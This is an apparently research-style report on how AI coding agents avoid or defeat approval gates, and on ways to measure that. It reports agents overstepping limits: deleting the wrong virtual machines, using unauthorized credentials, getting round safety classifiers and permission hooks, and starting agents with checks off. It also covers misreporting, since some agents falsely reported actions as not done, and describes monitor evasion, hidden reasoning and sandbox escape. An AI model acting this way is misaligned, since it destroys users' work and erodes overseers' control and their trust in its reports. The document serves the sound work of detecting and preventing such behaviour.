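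In three episodes, a control failed even though the user had understood it correctly. One Gemini CLI user had written rules against deleting branches, and the product listed 14 deny rules as active, but the agent deleted a branch twice. In 17 episodes, the control worked as designed, but the user couldn't see what it covered. Five users had relied on a written instruction as if the software enforced it, and another five hadn't known that the agent or product could do what it did.

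In one of the 17 cases, a Claude Code user had written safety rules for part of a project, but the rules applied to one way of opening files and not another. Under the product's own instructions, the agent was supposed to prefer the way that the rules did not cover. It worked that way, and a corrupted file reached the backups. Someone who saw only the agent's actions could easily have mistaken this for learned avoidance.

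No one in the 30 episodes noticed the problem before the action began, and 16 people noticed only after the damage was done. This is weak evidence about how attentive users are, because Yan included only cases where a boundary seemed to have failed or an attempt to stop or recover had gone wrong. A user who read a request and refused it would have had no incident to report.

In three of the episodes, the product instead blocked an action that the user had clearly authorized. Some users of the Codex desktop app had given the agent full access, turned off approval requests, and then authorized it to delete particular files and cache folders. The app blocked the deletions with the message "blocked by policy", without identifying a rule, and users could not approve them because approval requests were off. A hidden setting for each task had overridden the setting shown on screen. In a related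 case, a user had explicitly agreed to a delegated review, but the system rejected it because the consent had arrived through another task's output.

If an agent had found another way to delete those files, it would have done what the user wanted but bypassed a control. A count of circumvented restrictions would group it with agents that defied their users. Yan recommends that a product give a stable reason for each block and let the user approve exactly the blocked action.

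### What developers disclose about their own models

AI companies can search far more sessions than outsiders can. They publish some of the results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities, tests and risks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model, reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that it was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive, which is evidence against treating every such case as an honest mistake. In one listed example, Claude tried to pass its code off as a human's to avoid a second review, which is especially similar to avoiding an approval gate.

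Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 occasionally tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, to gain illegitimate access to a service. Its monitoring of internal use found such attempts in fewer than 0.01% of completions, a rate comparable to that of Mythos 5. Anthropic also reports a rate below 0.01% for the later Mythos 5.1. The cases included working around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks (checks that run before an action), sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Very rarely, the model started other agents with their permission checks disabled. Anthropic says that both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were trying to complete the user's task and had no independent goal.

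OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models, went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, though the absolute rates were low. OpenAI took recorded sessions from its own staff's coding work, had each model continue from the same points, and used another model to simulate the results of their commands. A monitor then rated any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. GPT-5.6 Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI observed no level 4 behaviour, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

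According to OpenAI, the causes were generally eagerness to finish and a permissive reading of instructions, in which the model treated anything the user hadn't clearly prohibited as allowed. In one case, a user authorized the model to delete three named virtual machines. When the model couldn't find them, it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking, and may have destroyed unsaved work. In another, a user asked the model to keep a job running, and it used credentials that the user hadn't authorized for that purpose.

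An approval gate might not have saved the virtual machines. Someone who has just asked for three deletions expects three approval requests, and would catch the mistake only by noticing that the names were different.

Some models also seem to judge the limits of their authority in a way that lets them finish the task. After a security incident in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute asked models whether the maintainer of a software project was a real person. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), the institute reports that Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for treating the maintainer as an intended target, and did so more often than less capable Anthropic models. The institute calls this "a form of 'motivated reasoning'", in which the model favours conclusions that would make it acceptable to finish the task. The models gave these reasons when questioned after the incident,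 so their answers may not match the reasoning behind the original actions.

Anthropic found something similar when it investigated cybersecurity incidents. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was working on the real internet, and was willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic considers these cases more serious than the behaviour in its earlier system cards. The low rates in those cards are therefore a poor guide to how bad the worst cases can be. The bias also matters for any approval gate that relies on the agent to decide when to ask, because an agent that wrongly concludes it has permission won't ask for approval.

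### One session in fifty or one completion in 10,000

Transluce's rate for severe evasion looks about 200 times as high as Anthropic's limit for circumvention. Much of the difference arises because Transluce's rate is per session and Anthropic's is per completion. A completion is normally one response from the model, and a session contains many. The sessions in *SWE-chat* average about 59 tool calls. If each call took one completion, a rate of 0.01% per completion could affect up to 0.6% of sessions, about a third of Transluce's figure. In sessions with 200 completions, it could affect up to 2%.

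That calculation shows that "under 0.01%" and "about 2%" can be compatible. It doesn't show that the two organizations found equally frequent misbehaviour, because Anthropic's figure is an upper limit, covers the company's own internal use, and doesn't include every skipped test that Transluce would count.

| Source | Figure | Share of | How a case gets counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | 1.9% | *SWE-chat* sessions | A judge model finds severe evasion of a check |
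| Tang and colleagues | 10.2% | Episodes of breakdown | The developer objects, and the agent had exceeded the request |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 | Under 0.01% | Monitored completions | Monitoring finds circumvention or illegitimate access |
| Anthropic, Gusto | About 10% | One company's sessions | Auto mode blocks at least one action |

The last row comes from the payroll company Gusto, which uses Claude Code's auto mode. A block doesn't necessarily mean the agent did anything wrong, because auto mode's classifier also stops some legitimate actions.

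The judge's errors can make the reported rate too high or too low. If 1% of 6,000 sessions contained severe evasion, and the judge found 80% of those but wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would report 107 cases, or 1.8%. It would report the same rate if 3% of sessions contained severe evasion and it found 60% of them with no false alarms. Transluce's second check reduces false alarms but can't recover cases the first judge missed.

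### A failed upload

Anthropic briefly describes an incident involving its own staff. Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when that failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

Publishing the report was the action that needed approval. Anthropic describes the first problem only as a failed upload, so there is no sign that anyone had refused it. Trying again, or saving the report somewhere else inside the company, would have been reasonable.

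The user presumably wanted colleagues to be able to open the report, and the choice of an internal drive was probably part of the request. If the agent understood its task as "put this report where people can open it", it might have seen the public site as a substitute. The public site would have given colleagues access but also made the report available to everyone else. This loss of privacy makes the alternative an overeager action.

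The agent's second choice triggered the gate, the classifier refused it, and the user got to decide, so the agent didn't avoid the gate. Coverage and review both worked. The incident would be better evidence of rerouting if the agent had found another public site after the refusal, but in Anthropic's account it didn't.

Anthropic published this example and two others to show that auto mode works. In one of the others, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control, which was far more power than the task required. This time nothing had failed beforehand, so a company that looked for unauthorized actions only after errors or refusals would miss it.

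### Did training against a gate cause this?

Like the tests of blocked agents, these records cover models only after training, so even a clear case of a skipped review doesn't show whether reviews had ever lowered the model's reward.

In Transluce's transcripts, agents often reasoned that skipping a check was "pragmatic" or "expedient", especially when the change was small. One wanted to skip a process that the user had explicitly requested because the overhead seemed disproportionate. This resembles learned avoidance, but the agent could have worked out for itself that a review takes time.

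OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 is stronger evidence that the models themselves affect the behaviour. Both continued the same sessions, so different tasks can't explain the difference. But the models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. OpenAI suspects that greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings is part of it, and found that instructions stressing persistence can strengthen the behaviour. It had also trained GPT-5.6 to work with more autonomy, without extra cautionary instructions.

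One of OpenAI's tests counts needless requests for confirmation as a way of avoiding work, which is reasonable when the agent already has permission. The card doesn't say that training penalized such requests. If training did penalize them, that would be one of the conditions under which theory predicts avoidance.

Tang and colleagues found that breakdowns per user message became rarer between February 2025 and April 2026, while constraint violations made up a growing share of them. Because breakdowns became rarer overall, the growing share doesn't mean that violations became more frequent. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code more reliably than obedience to developers' constraints. They can't test this with their data, since the models, the products and the work were all changing.

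Unrecorded cases are a greater problem for studying learned avoidance than for studying other kinds of overstepping. If an agent takes a route that needs no approval from the start, the developer may have nothing to complain about, so Tang and colleagues' method would miss it, and nobody would file a bug report. Transluce's judge first had to identify a check that applied to the work, so it would record no evasion if the route had none. All of these methods are better at finding agents that break a visible rule than agents that have learned to work where the rule doesn't apply.

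Changes in monitoring will also affect future counts. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use of the model where it can use tools, which should reveal more cases. But the company also reports that Astra's behaviour is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so a larger share of cases may go undetected. A rise or fall in recorded cases therefore won't by itself show whether agents are overstepping more or less often.

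## How to detect a failing reviewer or an avoided gate

How much harm an approval gate stops depends on its coverage (the share of harmful actions that trigger it) and the reviewer's catch rate (the share of harmful requests the reviewer rejects). Ordinary usage logs don't contain either rate. Nobody has worked out which of the logged requests were harmful, but a company can measure the catch rate by adding requests to which it already knows the right answer. A harmful action that doesn't trigger the gate leaves no request to count, so to estimate coverage, the company has to look at what agents did, whether or not they asked for approval.

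### Seeded prompts

A company can seed a prompt by displaying a dangerous-looking request at a random moment, in the usual format, and recording the reviewer's answer. The dangerous command must never run, even if the reviewer approves it. The software should then reveal the test. Otherwise, a developer who refused the request may spend an hour investigating why the agent tried to delete a database.

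The company also needs similar-looking harmless requests to measure how often reviewers refuse requests they should allow. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment that included both unsafe and legitimate requests. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four approval screens. Two screens showed the same facts, but one listed them by time and the other organized them around the combined effect of the agent's actions, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the arrangement. With only 20 people per screen, though, an experiment like this can easily miss a moderate difference.

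A reviewer who approves a seeded prompt may have read it and decided to allow it. A developer may know that the database is disposable, for example, and some of the approvals of overreach in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* were probably deliberate. The company can show the reviewer the same request again later, without time pressure, and ask whether they would allow it. If they would, the approval shouldn't count as a miss.

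Seeded prompts can also make reviewers look better than they are. A request to delete a database stands out in a project that has no database, whereas a harmful action in real use usually arises from the task itself, as when GPT-5.6 Sol deleted the wrong virtual machines. Regular tests make dangerous requests more common, which may keep reviewers more alert. That is good for safety, but the measured rate might not last if the tests stopped.

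### How many seeded prompts a test needs

Suppose a company wants to know whether its reviewers get worse during long sessions, as Anthropic's testers seemed to when their catch rate fell from about 17% to 5%. It randomly assigns some seeded prompts to appear early and others late. A standard formula gives the number needed in each group:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

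Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level, the chance of finding a difference when none exists, at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80%. With rates of 17% and 5%, the company would need about 103 seeded prompts per group, and would expect about 18 refusals in the early group and five in the late one.

Smaller changes take far more prompts. Detecting a fall from 17% to 11% would take about 520 per group.

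A single developer would take too long to supply these numbers. If one prompt in 200 is a test and the developer answers 50 prompts each working day, they see a test every four days and would need more than a year and a half to answer 103 tests. A team of 50 such developers would need just over eight days. Seeded prompts are therefore practical for monitoring a team, but seldom for judging one person.

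The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. But some people read carefully and others approve everything, so several answers from one person add less information than the same number from different people. If each person answers five seeded prompts and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2, the company needs 1.8 times as many answers, or about 185 per group.

Repeated testing creates false alarms too. A company that ran an independent test every week at the 5% level would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if its reviewers never changed. It could use a stricter threshold, or confirm each alarm with a second batch of prompts before acting on it.

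### Decision time, effort and runs of approvals

Because seeded prompts accumulate slowly, companies will also want signals from ordinary prompts. Decision time is the easiest to collect. Someone who approves a long, unfamiliar command in half a second can't have read it. But a developer who has seen the same test command fifty times may recognize it that quickly.

Comparing a reviewer's times for familiar and unfamiliar requests is more informative. If someone used to take two seconds over familiar requests and twelve over new ones, and now takes two seconds over both, they have probably stopped telling them apart.

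A long decision time can be just as misleading. In the pull request data from Yu and colleagues, the recorded time included hours when nobody was reading. For permission prompts, the software should start timing only when the prompt is on screen, although the person may still be looking elsewhere. If managers penalize fast answers, people can wait before they click.

Companies can also record reviewers' effort, such as whether they expanded a command, opened the script it would run or wrote a comment. Low effort is a false alarm when the request is simple or the agent's work has improved. It is most worrying when the approval prompt lacks the information needed to decide and the reviewer approves without opening anything else.

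Yu and colleagues suggest that a second person inspect long runs of consecutive approvals. Such runs are common even among careful reviewers. If a reviewer rightly approves 97% of requests, the chance of approving any particular 100 in a row is about 5%, but the chance of at least one such run in 1,000 requests is about 79%. The second person should therefore judge whether each request in the run deserved approval, ideally without seeing the first reviewer's decisions. Yu and colleagues also propose showing reviewers changes in their approval rate alongside data on later defects.

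A run of approvals is also a poor reason to give an agent more permissions automatically. Salerno and colleagues point out that such a run may not reflect growing trust.

### Recording results as well as commands

Prompt counts are even less useful for detecting an avoided gate. OpenAI reports that changing one setting, from manual approval to automated review, makes Codex stop for human approval about 200 times less often. Prompts also become rarer when users add allow rules, tasks get easier or an agent learns to work more safely. The count can stay constant while coverage falls if the agent moves its harmful actions to ungated routes and asks about harmless ones more often.

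A log of commands is better than a count of prompts, but it can still miss actions that bypass the gate. If an agent empties a folder with a tool the gate doesn't cover, a search for the gated tool's name won't find the deletion. A command that is uninformative in a prompt can also be uninformative in the log. The setup script in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* is an example.

The log therefore has to record what changed, including which files the agent created, altered or deleted, what access it gained, how much it spent and what data it sent elsewhere. It should also record what the agent read, because a log of changes would not show that the agent had read a password. For each action, the log has to include the rule that allowed or held it, and the times of the request, the answer and the action.

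The company then has to decide which results count as the same. "Customer data left the company" would cover an email, an upload and a public link. Similarly, the judge in Lim and Neo's audits looked for any action whose effect or purpose was to get round the lock. But a definition that is too broad causes false alarms. If the result is "shared a file", saving a report on an internal drive counts the same as publishing it.

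With such a log, the company can estimate coverage by examining a random sample of sessions, finding the harmful results and checking how many involved an action that triggered the gate. The sample has to be large if harm is rare. Even a good estimate won't show whether training caused the agent to choose ungated routes.

### A matched test of training

To find out whether training teaches a model to avoid the gate, researchers could start with one model and a set of tasks that each have two routes to the same result, only one of which is gated. They would test the model on these tasks with the gate on and off. They would then train two copies on a separate set of tasks, one with the gate and one without, and retest each copy on the original tasks with the gate on or off, as it was during that copy's training.

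These invented figures show how often the model takes the ungated route, as a share of all test tasks.

| Condition | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the gate | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
| Without the gate | 18% | 22% | 4 points |

The difference attributable to training under the gate is:

**(45 − 20) − (22 − 18) = 21 percentage points**

Economists call this method difference in differences. The 4-point rise without the gate is an estimate of the effect training would have had anyway, for instance by making the model better at using the ungated tool.

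The main assumption behind the 21-point estimate is that the first copy's use of ungated routes in the gated test would also have risen by 4 points if it had trained without the gate. This could be wrong, because training might make any model better at understanding rules, including those of a gate it has never encountered. Researchers can check by giving the copy that trained without the gate the same gated test. If it also takes the ungated route 45% of the time, training under the gate isn't the cause. If it does so 24% of the time, the result supports the estimate.

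Testing the gate-trained copy with the gate off is also useful. If it still takes the ungated route 45% of the time, it has learned a general preference for that route. If the figure drops to 22%, it prefers that route only when the gate is on.

Several other conditions have to hold:

- Both copies get the same training tasks and the same amount of training.
- The two routes are equally good apart from the gate.
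- The reviewer answers in the same way before and after training, which is easiest to ensure with a program.
- The log is equally good at detecting the ungated route in every test.

Researchers should also train several pairs of copies, because two training runs can turn out differently by chance. Even without that variation, 200 tasks per test would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 33 points.

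The total used to calculate the ungated route's share must include tasks the model abandons. Suppose that before training, the model takes the gated route in 80 of 100 tasks and the ungated route in the other 20. After training, it takes the gated route in 24, takes the ungated route in 20 and abandons 56. The ungated route's share of finished tasks has risen from 20% to 45%, although the model uses it no more often. This is a realistic danger, since the model in *Policy-Verified Self-Training* largely stopped doing some kinds of gated work after training on a gate's refusals.

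### Looking for actions just below a limit

If an agent needs approval to spend $500 or more, it can avoid the gate by keeping each purchase just under $500. Economists look for this kind of behaviour with bunching analysis, which tests whether unusually many cases fall just below a threshold.

Palguta and Pertold used this method in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (2017) to study purchases by public bodies in the Czech Republic. They found that after a reform let officials choose which firms could bid for contracts below certain values, contracts bunched just below those values. The limits determined whether a contract needed open competition rather than approval, but officials had a similar incentive to stay below them.

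An analyst would fit a smooth curve to the number of purchases an agent made at each price, leaving out prices near the approval limit. Suppose the limit is $500, and the curve predicts 60 purchases between $450 and $500, but the agent made 96. If it also made 36 fewer purchases than predicted just above $500, the most likely explanation is that about 36 purchases moved below the limit.

Purchases can bunch just below a $500 limit for other reasons, since shops often charge $499. The analyst can compare the results with those of agents that have no limit, or raise the limit to $600 and see whether the bunching moves with it. Even then, the agent may have done nothing wrong. Choosing a $480 hotel room over a $510 one avoids an approval prompt, but it also saves the user money. An agent that splits an $800 purchase into two of $400 won't add to the bunching just below $500, so the analyst should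 also add up the spending for each task.

It isn't clear whether anyone has applied bunching analysis to agents' logs. Studies of large collections of coding sessions by Transluce and by Tang and colleagues used language models to examine the transcripts instead. Bunching analysis also has limited use for coding agents, because most of their gates depend on the kind of action, not on an amount. It could work for limits on spending, records changed or messages sent. Auto mode also has a numerical limit, as it goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row. An agent that stopped unusually often after exactly two blocks would be worth investigating, though it might just have given up.

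### Forecasting violations from a model's internal state

Logs show an unauthorized action only after the agent has taken it. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) tried to predict such actions from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

One study used 24 types of task in which a single fact, such as a line in a policy, determined whether an important action was authorized. Each task had an authorized and an unauthorized version that were otherwise identical. Four open models of 20 to 30 billion parameters worked through more than 200,000 episodes with simulated tools. After reading the decisive fact, the models took the unauthorized action in 2% to 13% of episodes, depending on the model.

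Some agents acted first and then asked for permission as if they hadn't. When the reviewer refused, the agent could report that it had been unable to complete the action, although it had already succeeded. In a log of requests, this would look like a harmful action that the reviewer had stopped. An ordinary approval gate prevents this by holding the action until it is approved, but the problem can arise wherever the agent decides when to ask. A log therefore needs to record the time of the action as well as the time of the request.

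Across 1,081 violations, the agent's final report was false 70% of the time after a late request of this kind and 8% of the time otherwise. Part of that gap comes from differences between the models. One of them, Muse, often asked late and gave false reports about 70% of the time whether or not it had. After adjusting for the model and the type of task, Fayyazi and colleagues found that false reports were 2.8 times as likely after a late request, down from nearly nine times in the raw figures.

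The forecast is a weighted sum of the activations. Just before the agent acted, the forecast scored a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen permitted action from the same model and type of task 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Right after the agent read the decisive fact, the rate was only 58%.

A classifier that read the agent's text scored 0.93 just before the action, and a language model that read the agent's reasoning scored 0.94. The activations therefore gave no better warning than the text at that point, but checking them took under 20 microseconds per action, compared with 33 seconds for the language model.

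The researchers set the alarm to go off for about 10% of important actions that were authorized. In the tests, it caught 84% to 98% of violations. If 1% of important actions were unauthorized and the alarm caught 90% of them, about one alarm in twelve would be correct. If every alarm went to a person, that person would again get too many harmless requests.

After the first alarm in an episode, Fayyazi and colleagues instead had the model write that step again while they shifted its activations toward those associated with compliant behaviour. For later alarms, the system asked an approver before the action could run. The starting rates in the table are so high because the researchers restarted unauthorized episodes just before the original violation.

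| Model | Violations without the intervention | Violations with it | Authorized tasks completed without it | Authorized tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 70% | 9% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 | 41% | 7% | 95.5% | 95% |
| Muse | 35% | 20% | 100% | 99.5% |
| gpt-oss | 78% | 60% | 93% | 93.5% |

Intervening only once often just delayed the violation. With Gemma-4, 70% of the violations that a single intervention initially prevented occurred later in the episode. A company testing a safeguard should therefore monitor the agent until the end of the task.

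The approver in these tests was a program that applied the correct rule every time. A person who missed most dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, would stop fewer of the later attempts. The researchers also tried a language model that approved requests and referred unclear cases to a person. This setup kept the full benefit while referring a quarter of the requests, but they tested it on recorded requests, not in live episodes.

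The intervention also reduced false reports. Across Gemma-4, Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss, the share of episodes in which the agent committed a violation and then misreported it fell from 9.6% to 1.1%, mostly because there were fewer violations to misreport. With Muse, a similar intervention reduced misreported violations from 16.8% to 5.1%. Adding a shift in the activations toward honesty while the agent wrote its report brought no further improvement. A prompt meant to make reports more truthful instead raised gpt-oss's rate of false reports from 16% to 42%.

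The forecast's main weakness for detecting an avoided gate is that it depends on the agent believing an action is unauthorized. When attackers planted instructions that appeared to come from the user, the agents believed them, and the alarm didn't go off until the researchers had recalibrated it on 29 tasks. An agent that has learned to use an ungated tool may likewise treat that tool as permitted. The researchers also didn't test models trained to evade the alarm. In Uesato and colleagues' experiment, agents learned to get past a tampering detector that they trained against.

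### Limits of reading an agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can search it for signs that the agent plans to get around a restriction. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and final answers. A few months later, OpenAI found that models were bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, which suggests they would also struggle to hide things from a monitor.

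Newer models are harder to monitor. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

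One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving out particular content when told to, though they still have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. Because AISI gave the models explicit instructions, the result doesn't show how often they leave things out in ordinary use.

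In a study at OpenAI, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without writing when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over its written reasoning. They expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models become more intelligent.

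Wang and colleagues acknowledge that both measures are imperfect. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and a model's control over its reasoning isn't always bad for monitoring. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared twelve models and found that the ability to leave content out sometimes went with worse monitoring, while the ability to add content or change its style mostly went with better monitoring.

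A monitor that checks only an agent's actions also has limits. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering such a monitor in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off.

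Reading an agent's reasoning is still worthwhile. Davies and Bearman note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) that OpenAI thinks its reasoning monitor would probably have caught its agents' unsanctioned activity in the Hugging Face incident if the monitor had been running. They recommend that developers publish how many harmful actions their monitors miss, and how much better the monitors do when they can see the agent's reasoning than when they see only its actions.

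Such a monitor could miss learned avoidance even if the model wrote down all of its reasoning honestly. If training has made an ungated tool the agent's usual choice, the agent may select it routinely, without ever mentioning approval in its reasoning. An agent that deliberately works around a refusal, by contrast, has a reason to think about that refusal.
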